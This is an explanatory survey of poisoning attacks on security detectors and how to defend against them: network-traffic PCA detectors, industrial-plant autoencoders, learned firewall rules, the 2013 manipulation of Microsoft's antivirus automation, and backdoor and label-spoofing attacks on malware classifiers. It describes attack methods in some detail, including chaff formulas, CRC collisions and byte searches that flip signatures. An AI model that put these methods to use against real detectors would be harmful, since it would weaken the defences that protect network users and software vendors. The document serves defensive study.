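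The detector gets around this with principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Link volumes tend to rise and fall together, for example between night and day, so four directions capture most of the variation in all 54 numbers. The detector subtracts the average from each new measurement and splits the result into a part that lies along the four directions and a remainder y_a. It raises an alarm if

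‖y_a‖² > Q

where Q is a threshold based on how large the remainder normally gets. A flood along one flow raises an odd combination of links, which the four directions explain badly, so the remainder is large.

To make the flood look ordinary, the attacker spends the week before it sending junk traffic, which the researchers call chaff, along the same flow. The amount of chaff has to vary, because steady chaff would only raise the average, which the detector subtracts. PCA picks the directions in which traffic varies most, so irregular chaff turns those directions toward the attacker's flow. When the flood comes, much of it falls into the part of the traffic that the detector treats as normal.

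The simplest scheme decides at random in each time slot whether to add a fixed amount. A better one uses the current volume y(t) on the link where the attacker's traffic enters, and adds

(max{0, y(t) − α})^θ

Here α is a traffic cut-off, typically the link's average volume (not the false-positive cap above), and θ sets the strength of the attack. This attacker adds nothing when traffic is below α and increasingly more as traffic rises above it, which amplifies existing swings in volume.

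On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% extra traffic to the links of the poisoned flow doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Using more than four directions did not protect the detector.

The follow-up paper, *ANTIDOTE* by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), added an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. With 10% extra traffic, this attacker got 38% of floods through, and with about 30% extra, around 90%. No real attacker has such knowledge, and the researchers thought 30% extra would probably give the attack away. But even this attacker did best by adding chaff only to the links of the target flow, which someone who controls a single entry site can also do.

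To measure these rates, the researchers trained the detector on one week and tested it on the next, where they simulated a flood of the same size in each of 144 flows at each of 2,016 time slots. They picked the two weeks in which the unpoisoned detector did best, so the 4% starting point makes it look somewhat better than it usually is.

### Poisoning over several weeks

The detector retrains every week on traffic it didn't flag, so it may exclude some of the chaff if an attacker adds a lot at once. The Boiling Frog attack starts with very little chaff and adds more each week. Each new model trains on the chaff that the previous one missed, so it tolerates more. In the 2008 tests, Rubinstein and colleagues reached a 50% chance of evading detection by increasing traffic by 5% a week for three weeks. If the increases compound, that is about 16% extra traffic by the third week.

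The multi-week tests in the 2009 paper used artificial traffic. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much from week to week that the PCA detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. They generated artificial weeks with regular daily cycles, random noise and occasional anomalies, and argued that success against PCA in a setting this easy for the detector was strong evidence. That argument is fair for PCA, but the tests don't show how the attack would do on a network whose traffic drifts, where natural changes might either hide the chaff or undo its effect. The detector's inconsistency on the real data is another reason for a defender to doubt it.

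ANTIDOTE is also the name of the replacement detector that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed. It still looks for a few directions that describe normal traffic, but it chooses them by a measure of spread that a minority of extreme values can't change much. PCA relies on the standard deviation. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.486 × median |rᵢ − median(r)|

The factor 1.486 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The measurements 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 1.2 and a MAD of about 1.5. If an attacker changes the 12 to 40, the standard deviation rises to about 10, but the MAD does not change.

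ANTIDOTE also replaces the average with a type of median and sets the alarm threshold differently. The original threshold assumes that the remainders follow a normal distribution, but in practice large remainders were more common than a normal distribution would produce. ANTIDOTE therefore fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, again using medians.

The researchers describe ANTIDOTE's improvement over the PCA detector as dramatic. With moderate amounts of chaff, the PCA detector began to approach random guessing, while ANTIDOTE limited the increase in missed floods, rejected more of the contaminated data and protected nearly all flows. Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE did about as well as PCA. In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, a later textbook chapter on this work, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) add that ANTIDOTE also kept a significantly lower false-positive rate under poisoning.

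A median gives little protection once an attacker has altered about half of the measurements, and someone who controls an entry site can add traffic in any time slot. The chaff schemes in these papers exploit ordinary PCA's dependence on variance, so the tests are weaker evidence of how ANTIDOTE would perform against chaff designed to defeat it.

### Detectors for industrial plants

For a while there was evidence that neural networks resist gradual poisoning better. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems, which run facilities such as water plants and factories. The detector monitors physical readings such as tank levels, flow rates and pump states. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short stretch of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on normal operation,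 it reconstructs normal readings well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

The attacker in this study controls a sensor and might report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the plant keeps filling it until it overflows. The plant's controller and the detector both receive the false reading. To prepare, the attacker sends milder false readings, and the detector retrains on those that raise no alarm. In one of the paper's two methods, the attacker tries a reading halfway between the current one and the intended one. If that would raise an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. Otherwise, the detector learns the reading and the attacker continues from there.

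Kravchik and Shabtai used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at a university in Singapore. The autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten of the recorded attacks that matched their assumed attacker. They concluded that detectors of physical processes may be more robust than malware detectors or image classifiers. This is plausible because physical readings constrain each other. A tank can't fill without water flowing in, so a single false reading may not fit the rest. The detector also checks overlapping stretches of time, so each false value has to fit several of them.

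This finding did not hold up in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), which tested each of seven SWaT attacks again, against detectors that processed 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time. The halfway method hid the attack in 25 of the 28 combinations, often with fewer than ten poisoned stretches of data. All three failures involved the same attack, in which the sensor reports a slowly falling water level, and the researchers had given the detector a stricter threshold for that attack.

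The change in method may explain the reversal. The SWaT recordings contain the false readings from each attack but not the true values behind them, which the attacker would know. For the later study, the researchers gave up reconstructing those values and instead imitated the attacks on normal recordings. They also had the detector watch only three or four of the 51 signals, those most closely tied to each attack. That leaves fewer readings to contradict the false one, so a detector that watches the whole plant might do better.

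The next experiment used a simulated chemical plant, which was much harder to poison. The plant's controllers respond to false readings as they arrive and change other readings, and too much poison can shut the plant down before the real attack. The attacker needed one extra model to predict how the plant would react and another to predict shutdowns, both trained on many runs of the same simulator. With these, 4 to 11 poisoned stretches were enough in all four attacks. Three of the attacks then raised no alarm, and the fourth raised alarms only just before the plant shut down, too late to be useful.

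These attackers also knew everything about the detector. When the defender used a different kind of neural network than the attacker had prepared for, the poison failed in all 70 tests, although it still moved the detector in the attacker's direction. On artificial signals, the researchers could eventually hide almost any attack, but they note that normal drift in a real plant would spoil poisoning that takes too long.

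The study also found some defences with fairly small drawbacks. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and on the SWaT data the defender could cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Looking at longer stretches of readings also helped, but lowered the overall detection score by 2–4%. Running two detectors side by side, one with short stretches and one with long ones, worked better than either alone. For the larger of two test attacks, the attacker needed 62 poisoned stretches against the pair, compared with 8 against one detector and 5 against the other.

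### Firewalls that learn what to allow

A web application firewall sits in front of a website and blocks dangerous requests, usually by comparing them with known attacks. It can also learn what each form field normally contains and block everything else. For example, if people only put letters and digits in the username field, the firewall can reject a username that contains database commands, even if nobody has seen that attack before.

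*WAPP* (2026), a study by the Cairo security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egyptian branch, tested how much poisoning makes it unsafe to learn such rules from live traffic. The researchers mixed attack requests into 990 normal ones for the login page of a practice website, then sent ten attacks to the firewall. With clean training data, the learned rule blocked all ten. With about two attack requests in the training data (0.2%), it let through 17% of the attacks on average. With about five (0.5%), it let through half, and from 1% upward it let through all of them.

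These rates are far lower than the 5.5% to 15.2% that an attacker needed against the average-based detector, probably because an average dilutes each attack point among all the others, while a list of permitted characters doesn't. If the rule allows every character seen in training, one request containing a quotation mark is enough to allow quotation marks. The test assumes that the poisoned requests have already got past the firewall's existing rules, since the system would not learn from blocked ones. Poisoning also caused no false positives in the researchers' pilot test, so a cap like Kloft and Laskov's would not have detected it.

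Learning was unsafe for a free-text comment field even without poisoning. After training on clean data, the rule let through 30% of the attacks because ordinary comments contain the same punctuation.

To defend against poisoning, WAPP screens traffic before learning from it. It ignores requests that the existing rules flagged or that the website answered with an error. It learns a rule only from at least 50 requests, sent from at least 50 internet addresses and spread over at least 12 hours. It allows a special character in a field only if at least 90% of the field's values contain that character.

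The researchers tested this on 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests to a mock airport website. They calculated resilience from two failure rates: the share of attacks that got through and the share of rules that let in at least one attack. With all the trust signals on, resilience rose from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older method of profiling web requests. The share of attacks that got through fell from 35% to 9%.

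The 90% rule for characters contributed the most to resilience, which dropped to 77% without it. An optional cap on how many requests each address can contribute, similar to the limits Bursztein recommends for Gmail, made no difference in these tests. The researchers also simulated an attacker who met the conditions on sources and timing by using 60 addresses over more than 12 hours. The attack still failed because the character the attacker wanted never appeared in more than half of the values. Reaching 90% could be much easier on a field that hardly anyone uses.

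The 90% rule treats rare legitimate characters the same way as rare malicious ones. With its default settings, *WAPP* blocked every attack on the login and comment fields at poisoning rates of up to 10%. It also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment, although the researchers had set a 5% limit on false positives.

Part of the problem is how WAPP generates its rules. In a separate test with clean data, the researchers used a language model to generate rules from the same traffic profiles. For the username field, the language model's rule blocked all ten attacks and none of 50 legitimate names, while the standard method blocked 38 of the 50. For comments, the language model's rule blocked 13 of 50 legitimate values, compared with 39 for the standard method, but it missed two of the ten attacks. The researchers kept the standard method as the default, partly because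 it needs no language model and partly because most of its rules also reject unexpected form fields. They suggest that the language model could propose a list of allowed characters for each field for a person to approve.

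## The 2013 attack on Microsoft's antivirus automation

Antivirus products recognise much of the malware they block using signatures, which are patterns that match one malicious file or a group of related ones. By 2013 Microsoft was receiving so many files that it had automated much of the work of judging them and writing signatures. On 7 March that year, the automation issued signatures that matched three harmless programs: an installer for a Brother printer, a service from Epson and a utility called File Scout. Microsoft's products began flagging all three as malware.

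In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder (2013) explained the mistake to the industry on Microsoft's behalf. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft released fixes within eight hours. One day before the false detections, someone had submitted hundreds of clean files containing fragments of signatures from Microsoft and other antivirus companies.

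### How a printer installer came to match a Trojan

Batchelder and Jia (2013), in their conference slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe the automation as a pipeline. It starts by collecting files from customers and other security companies, so the attacker did not have to break into Microsoft. The attacker uploaded files to VirusTotal, a public scanning service that shares submissions with antivirus companies, and used the Tor network to hide where the connections came from. Batchelder and Jia report about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April.

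Each file was an ordinary program with clean code and a signature fragment inserted into its resource section, the part of a Windows program that holds things like icons and menus.

In the analysis stage, the system inspects and runs each file, compares it with patterns that human analysts have written, and collects other companies' verdicts. Microsoft's system mistook the crafted files for disguised malware. Many other companies also wrote signatures for the files and passed them on. This attack is label spoofing, in which an attacker makes trusted labellers, such as antivirus engines, mislabel an item.

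Automatic classification then uses the analysis and the file's reputation to determine whether the file is malicious and assign it to a malware family. This step presumably gave a printer installer the name of a Trojan.

The worst error came in signature generation. The system can write a static signature, which should match a single file, or a proactive one, which should also match unseen variants. For the crafted files, it wrote proactive signatures based on the clean code. If a crafted file consisted of printer code A and a signature fragment B, the system classified the file as malicious because of B but wrote a signature for A. The genuine installer also contained A, so the signature matched it. A partner company that had copied one of Microsoft's signatures got a false positive too.

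Microsoft had safeguards against this kind of mistake. It checked new signatures against a large collection of clean files, and after release it monitored telemetry, the reports that customers' machines send back. The three programs may have been missing from the clean collection, which can never be complete. Telemetry can reveal a false positive only after it has affected some customers. Batchelder told Reuters that many customers called to complain about the printer software, and that it took about six hours to work out that the software resembled a file Microsoft had already ruled malicious.

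Microsoft's automation applied rules, analysts' patterns and other companies' verdicts and produced signatures, but it did not fit a statistical model to the files. Still, the attacker could add files but not edit anyone else's, much like a spammer poisoning a filter. This was an availability attack, though on a few programs rather than on good files in general.

The attacker needed very little data, because a signature can come from one file even if the system receives millions of others. If Microsoft took in a million files during those five weeks, the crafted ones made up 0.03% of them. A bad signature is easy to withdraw, but a statistical classifier trained on the same wrong labels might need retraining. Researchers do use labels from antivirus engines. The Android malware dataset *MH-1M* (2025), for example, draws on the number of VirusTotal engines that flag each file.

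### Two thousand junk files

A second wave began on 29 April and was still continuing when Batchelder and Jia gave their talk in October. It consisted of about 2,000 junk files, again sent to VirusTotal through Tor. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the first wave had tested the automation for weaknesses and that the second was testing the signatures.

Microsoft's static signatures relied on a CRC, a short checksum designed to catch accidental errors in data, which offers no protection against someone deliberately making two files match. With the common 32-bit version, anyone can calculate four extra bytes that give a file any chosen checksum. One junk file had the same static signature as Simda, a real Trojan. Another matched VisualBoyAdvance, a legitimate program for playing Game Boy games on a computer. If Microsoft had issued a static signature for the second file, its products would have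 flagged the game program as well. According to the slides, the wave "almost" caused a false positive.

The junk files also contained fragments of other companies' signatures, so that vendors Microsoft trusted would flag them. Batchelder and Jia worried that someone would combine the two tricks by altering real malware until its static signature matched a victim's clean program, adding fragments that made a trusted vendor flag it, and submitting it. Microsoft would then block the victim's program automatically.

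This attack would be harder to catch than the March attack because the submitted file really would be malware. The label would be correct, which makes this a clean-label attack, and an analyst who checked the file by hand would approve the verdict. The weak checksum would cause all of the damage.

Microsoft searched the previous three months for signs that anyone had already done this. It found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. It also checked whether attackers were sending false telemetry, which could give a bad file a good reputation or make an unknown file look widespread enough to need a signature. About one in 100,000 of the machines reporting to Microsoft used Tor. These machines seemed to be infected at four times the rate of others but sent junk telemetry at only a tenth of the usual rate, and the slide gives the result as "Nothing found".

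That is only weak evidence that the telemetry was clean, because an attacker could have sent false reports from ordinary connections. The slides are also slightly inconsistent on this point, since elsewhere they contain a warning about suspect telemetry arriving every month and list telemetry sent through Tor among the things Microsoft had seen. The safest reading is that Microsoft suspected false telemetry but could not confirm it.

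### Why one company's verdict spreads

The Spanish security company Hispasec launched VirusTotal in 2004, and Google bought it in 2012 (Abrams, *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths*, 2017). Anyone can upload a file and have dozens of antivirus engines scan it. In return, antivirus companies get new malware samples (VirusTotal, *Maintaining a healthy community*, 2016). VirusTotal also forwards malware to the companies whose engines missed it. When a few engines flag a harmless file, VirusTotal may therefore send it to the other companies as malware they missed.

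A careful company would analyse the file before adding a signature. But *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) reports that millions of new malware samples appear each month and that analysing one by hand can take hours. Copying a verdict is much faster, and the verdict is usually right.

Product tests gave companies another reason to copy. *On the way to better testing*, a post by the Moscow antivirus company Kaspersky, argues that magazines wanted cheap tests with huge numbers of files. Testers could not check them all, so they labelled many by where they came from and how many scanners flagged them. A company that correctly ignored a harmless file would then lose points if its rivals had flagged it. Two of the crafted files from 2013 reached the August test set of AV-Test, a testing lab. Antivirus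 companies had passed them to services that pool samples, which passed them to testers.

Kaspersky had demonstrated three years earlier that antivirus companies copied each other's detections. A German computer magazine ran the first test. It created one clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then created 20 clean files, added false detections for 10 of them, and uploaded all 20 several times over a few days. After 10 days, other companies were flagging all 10 of those files, with up to 14 companies flagging a single file.

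Kaspersky presented the experiment to journalists in January 2010, which annoyed some of its competitors. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) points out that several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one labelled them merely "suspicious". Kaspersky accepted that aggressive heuristics, rules of thumb for spotting new malware, probably caused some of the detections. Results for the ten files without a false detection could have shown how many detections heuristics caused, but Kaspersky's post doesn't give them. ESET also noted that at least two products later flagged a trivial test program built with the same compiler and settings. If those products had learned to treat the compiler's output as a sign of malware, the experiment had affected software that nobody had submitted, much as happened with the printer installer.

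The Russian company Dr.Web ran a similar test, which its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web slightly modified two clean files and sent them to a testing lab, saying they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half the products flagged them within a week. Dr.Web never flagged them, so no other vendor could have copied the verdict from it. The first seven detections probably came from heuristics that treated the modifications as suspicious. Copying is a more plausible explanation for the later ones, though two files are too few to be sure.

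Larger studies have since tried to measure how much engines influence each other. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 engines on VirusTotal rescan 14,423 new files daily for over a year. Some groups of engines gave such similar verdicts that the researchers advise against treating them as independent. They also looked for cases where one engine changed its verdict to match another's soon after the other gave it, and concluded that copying was widespread.

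Timing alone cannot prove copying, because two companies may discover the same malware in the same week. Joyce and colleagues analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 and found that direct links, such as copying or licensing another company's engine, explained less of the agreement between engines than researchers had thought. The relationships between engines also changed quickly. Whatever the reason for the agreement, 15 detections are not 15 separate judgments. If ten engines follow one leader, an attacker who fools the leader can get all 11 to report the same wrong result.

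### What Microsoft changed

Batchelder and Jia list these changes:

- The automation now tries to recognise crafted clean files, and writes only static signatures for them.
- Static signatures must also match the file's SHA-1 hash, a much longer fingerprint than a CRC. In 2013 nobody had a practical way to make a file match the SHA-1 hash of someone else's program.
- Microsoft monitors incoming telemetry for anomalies.
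- Companies that share samples have to attest where they got them.
- The automation no longer gives "credit" for detections, apparently so that another company's verdict does not raise a file's priority or count against it.
- Microsoft also set out to make the industry more aware of the problem and to work on it with other vendors in a joint group.

The first two changes depend on each other. Static signatures alone would not have contained the damage, because an attacker could make them match clean programs. With the SHA-1 check, a mistaken signature should hit only the crafted file, which no customer has. But such a signature is nearly useless against real malware, because changing a single byte evades it. Microsoft therefore still needed proactive signatures elsewhere, and the protection is limited by how well Microsoft can tell a crafted clean file from disguised malware.

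Proof of origin addresses a different weakness, since nobody had ever seen the crafted files on a real computer. A company that had to say where it found them would have had little to report. But the company's sources may be anonymous, as they were here, and an attacker could create a history for a file by infecting a few of their own machines.

Other projects tried to improve what antivirus companies know about clean software. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) describes the Clean file Metadata eXchange, which two industry researchers first proposed in 2013, and a VirusTotal project for correcting false detections of large software companies' files. VirusTotal now also runs Monitor, a service described in its *Antivirus Partners*. Software developers upload their own programs, antivirus engines scan them periodically, and an antivirus company is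 notified when its engine flags one. VirusTotal verifies who the developers are, so an attacker should find it much harder to add files to this collection than to the stream of suspicious ones. Monitor would not have prevented the false detection of the Brother installer, but it might have spared Microsoft some of the six hours it spent investigating.

### Who sent the files

Nobody has publicly established who attacked Microsoft. On 14 August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly sabotaging competitors for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets, and said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying. They said Kaspersky's engineers added bad code to common programs and sent the altered files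 anonymously to VirusTotal so that rivals would flag the originals.

This closely resembles what happened to Microsoft, but Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer attack. The former employees would not describe any specific attack in detail. The resemblance is weak evidence of Kaspersky's involvement, because anyone who had followed the 2010 experiment could have worked out the method.

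In a statement, the company called the accusations false and described the 2010 experiment as a one-off that it had made public (Kaspersky, 2015). It also said that it had been a victim. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote that the company's products had wrongly flagged three legitimate programs in November 2012: the client for the games platform Steam, the Russian company Mail.ru's game centre and the Chinese messaging program QQ. Over several months, the company had received dozens of slightly modified copies of these programs with malicious code added, and had stored them as malware. The false positives appeared only when the programs' owners released updates, which resembled the stored copies. An attacker could therefore plant the files and wait for an ordinary update to trigger the false positives.

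Two weeks after the first story, Reuters reported on emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to discuss using false positives against AVG and to claim success with a similar trick in China in 2002 and 2003. If genuine, the emails suggest that he had considered such an attack, but they do not confirm that the company carried one out against AVG, and they predate the Microsoft incident by more than three years. Kaspersky replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda.

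Avast had found many doctored network drivers, and its chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. AVG's former technology chief recalled waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin that October. According to Eugene Kaspersky, some participants suspected another antivirus company, while others thought a malware author might be trying to learn how to avoid detection.

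Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit. "It doesn't really matter who it was," he told Reuters, because the whole industry's systems had relied on trust and he wanted to fix that.

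## Malware classifiers trained on submitted samples

Besides signatures, many antivirus products use a classifier, a statistical model that estimates from a file's properties whether it is malware. Companies train these classifiers on much the same submitted files and antivirus verdicts that Microsoft's automation relied on in 2013. An attacker who submits files can therefore try to influence how the classifier treats new files.

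### From a file to a list of numbers

Most of the classifiers in this section use static analysis, examining a file without running it. They first turn the file into numbers, called features. EMBER, a widely used public dataset, describes each Windows program with 2,351 of them. Some are simple, such as the file's size, its timestamp and how many web addresses it contains. Most come from hashing, which assigns many different text strings and function names to a fixed number of slots and counts how many land in each. A learning algorithm such as LightGBM then uses the features to build a series of decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it.

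*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) explains why security companies depend on outsiders for training data. A good classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes programs that companies write for their own use, many versions of popular products, and software built with different compilers. Security companies therefore buy files from platforms such as VirusTotal, along with the antivirus engines' labels, and may add a small collection they have checked themselves.

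### Hiding a trigger in harmless programs

Severi and colleagues designed a clean-label backdoor for this supply chain. The attacker takes harmless programs, sets a few of their features to chosen values and uploads them. The engines correctly label the programs harmless, and the vendor trains on them. If the training data includes enough of these files, the classifier learns to treat this combination of values as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then gives new malware the same values so that the classifier will label it harmless.

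To choose the values, the attacker uses SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions. SHAP splits the score of one file into contributions from its features:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is a baseline, M is the number of features and φⱼ is the contribution of feature j. A positive contribution pushes the score toward a malware label and a negative one toward a harmless label. Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how much the classifier relies on that feature and in which direction it pushes the score.

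The researchers tried two main strategies for choosing a trigger. A rare-value trigger sets the features that matter most to the classifier to values that few files have. Hardly any other training files with those values contradict the poison, so it has a strong effect. To build a blended trigger, the attacker starts with the feature that points most strongly toward harmless software and picks a common value that also points that way. The attacker then discards every file without that value and repeats the process on the rest. The resulting combination already occurs in real harmless programs, which makes the poison harder to find.

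The EMBER training set had 600,000 files, half of them malware. Severi and colleagues counted only malware that the unpoisoned classifier had caught, so detection started at 100%. When the attacker could change any feature, poisoning 6,000 files (1%) with an eight-feature trigger cut LightGBM's detection of malware carrying that trigger to below 3%. With 1,500 poisoned files (0.25%), detection was 31%. Accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed.

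The attack worked less well on a neural network, which still detected 37% of the malware carrying a 16-feature trigger at the 1% poisoning rate. The attacker needed a 128-feature trigger to push detection below 1%. Adding poisoned files did not always help the attacker. With one 16-feature trigger, the network's detection rate rose from 21% to 54% as the number of poisoned files went from 3,000 to 12,000.

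### The file still has to run

An attacker cannot set most of these features at will. It is very difficult to work out which change to a program would produce a given hashed count, so Severi and colleagues removed the hashed features, which left 35. Some of those depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section also raises the total number of sections. In the end, their tool could set 17 features in an arbitrary Windows program.

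One of their triggers required a file of exactly 1,202,385 bytes that contained 279 web addresses and had a timestamp from September 2011. The researchers tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They could modify 75 of the harmless programs, all of which stayed harmless, but only 47 of the malicious programs could be given the trigger and still behave maliciously. Excessive size caused more than 90% of the failures, because the tool could pad a small program to the required size but could not shrink a large one. An attacker who can choose or write suitable malware could still use the backdoor, but it would not work for all malware.

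The next table shows how much malware the classifiers still caught when the attacker could make only practical changes.

| Classifier and files | Poisoning rate (files) | Detection with a rare-value trigger | Detection with a blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, Windows programs | 1% | 59% | 83% |
| Neural network, Windows programs | 1% | 41% | 85% |
| Random forest, PDF documents | 1.5% | not tested | 21% |
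| Linear classifier, Android apps | 2% | not tested | 43% |

The PDF result comes from a dataset of only 10,000 files, and the attack's success varied a lot at lower poisoning rates. In the hardest Windows test, the attacker saw a fifth of the training data, designed a blended trigger on a different type of model and changed only the 17 features. Detection fell by about 11 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate and by about 40 points at 4% (24,000 files).

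Severi and colleagues tested three defences that filter the training data. They made the defender's task easier by assuming that the defender knows the attacker will use important features, so each filter used only the 32 most important ones.

- **Isolation forest** removes files that are easy to separate from the rest. It found all 6,000 poisoned files with rare-value triggers, and detection went back above 99%. It also discarded between 11,000 and 15,000 harmless files. Against blended triggers it found about 200 of the 6,000 and did not help. When it looked at all the features instead of 32, it found only about 1% of the poison.
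- **Clustering** looks for suspiciously tight groups. It never found all the poison, and it threw away more than 90,000 harmless files in every test.
- **Spectral signatures** score files by how far they lie along the main direction in which the harmless files vary, and the defender drops the top 15%. This raised the neural network's detection of malware with a blended trigger from 85% to 97%, but lowered LightGBM's from 83% to 79%. It cost about 45,000 harmless files each time.

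On Windows programs, the attacker had to choose between a strong trigger that one filter could remove and a hidden one that let through only about one malware sample in six. The PDF and Android results suggest that this trade-off does not hold everywhere, because the blended trigger was also strong there.

### Turning harmless apps into labelled malware

An attacker can also try to control the label the engines give. *Trust Under Siege*, by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, describes AndroVenom, a label-spoofing method for Android apps. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in a journal in March 2026.

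An Android app is an archive of code, settings and resources, with resources such as images and screen layouts kept in a folder called res. Antivirus engines scan this folder, but the three feature extractors in the study, Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan, ignore it. They use information such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The attacker can therefore change an app's label without changing its features by adding a tiny, well-known malicious file to the folder. The researchers picked ten such files, including a 55-byte image and a 22-byte text file. The app never uses the added file, so it works as before.

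This attack resembles one on Microsoft in 2013, in which someone put signature fragments in the resource section of printer software. Lan and colleagues believed they were the first to analyse the technique. Their main addition is to examine how the false labels affect a statistical classifier.

The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged, by an average of 13 of 62 engines, although the paper's introduction gives the average as 20. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps they had unpacked, repacked and uploaded without adding anything. This difference is strong evidence that the added file caused the verdicts. In a separate test on nine Android antivirus products without internet access, each of the 19,067 altered apps that the researchers managed to install was flagged by at least one product.

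Dataset builders differ on whether 13 detections make an app malware. Many researchers use a threshold of about 10 or lower, while EMBER's malware had at least 40 detections. A threshold of 40 would keep apps with 13 detections out of the malware class, but it would also exclude real malware that most engines do not yet detect.

The researchers then simulated the poisoning to avoid contaminating public data. They used about 41,000 apps, roughly half of them malware, and trained the classifiers on 80%. This table gives the share of malware detected when each classifier's threshold allows one false alarm per 1,000 harmless apps.

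| Features and classifier | No poison | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85% | 84% | 77% | 72% |
| Drebin, linear | 60% | 57% | 40% | 23% |
| Drebin, neural network | 55% | 43% | 6% | 8% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60% | 56% | 50% | 41% |
| MalScan, random forest | 68% | 66% | 63% | 56% |

At 1% poison, the best classifier lost about one percentage point, which is less than its normal variation between runs. Only the neural network, the weakest detector to begin with, lost a lot. Lan and colleagues' claim that classifiers suffer denial of service from as little as 1% poison is therefore too strong for most of these results. The high poisoning rates are also more extreme than they look, because Lan and colleagues describe them as shares of the harmless apps, but the counts match shares of the whole training set. At 20%, about two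 in five harmless apps had the wrong label.

The simulation also seems to change the labels of apps already in the training set. A real attacker could only add altered copies. If the vendor had collected the originals, they would stay in the data with correct labels, which should reduce the damage.

### Five copies of TikTok

In the more worrying experiment, Lan and colleagues made slightly different versions of TikTok's features, labelled them all as malware and added them to the training data. They then tested whether the classifier flagged the genuine app. They call this an integrity attack because overall accuracy stays the same, but in the terms used here it is a targeted availability attack because it makes the system reject a good file.

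At a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, five versions, or 0.015% of the training data, were enough to make the neural network flag TikTok in 80% of runs and every other classifier flag it in all runs. At the stricter threshold of 0.1%, five versions still worked in 80–90% of runs against the two random forests and 60% against the neural network, but never against the linear classifier or the boosted trees. The attack succeeded in every run against the boosted trees only at 500 versions, and it still failed against the linear classifier at 1,000. A product that scans thousands of harmless files on each device would need something like the stricter threshold.

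The researchers tested a defence called Deep k-NN, which compares each training file's label with those of its k nearest neighbours and removes files whose labels don't match. It failed at the looser threshold, where the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs against every classifier. The copies lie so close together that their nearest neighbours are other copies with false labels, so the labels match. Even with no attack, the defence with k = 3 cut the MalScan classifier's detection rate at the strict threshold from 67% to under 19%.

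But this test used 100 copies. With k = 11, a copy from a group of five has only four other copies among its 11 neighbours, so the genuine apps nearby might outvote them. The experiment shows that the defence fails against a larger attack, but not that it would miss the five-copy one.

For Severi and colleagues' explanation-guided backdoor, the attacker's files must enter the training data as harmless software, and the attacker must later build the trigger into each piece of malware. AndroVenom's files must enter as malware, and the attacker then has nothing more to do, because the false alarms fall on an app that someone else made. According to Lan and colleagues, researchers often collect harmless apps from the Google Play store, which vets them, but take malware from platforms that accept anyone's uploads. AndroVenom's files would therefore be much easier to get into such a dataset than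 the backdoor's.

### Flipping labels in both directions

AndroVenom's mass attack depends on a folder that classifiers ignore, so a vendor could weaken the attack by extracting features from that folder too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, removed this dependence with Bi-Iocane, which changes the few bytes that an engine's signature may depend on. This can reverse the engine's verdict while barely affecting the classifier's features, which come from the whole file.

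To find the bytes, the attacker overwrites the second half of a malicious file and scans it. If the engine no longer flags the file, an important byte was in that half. If it still does, the attacker looks in the first half. Each scan halves the search area, so a one-megabyte file takes about 20 scans, and the researchers needed 19 on average. Overwriting the bytes they found made a single engine classify malware as harmless 91% of the time. Copying such bytes into harmless programs worked on 10 of 13 engines, with an average success rate of 86%.

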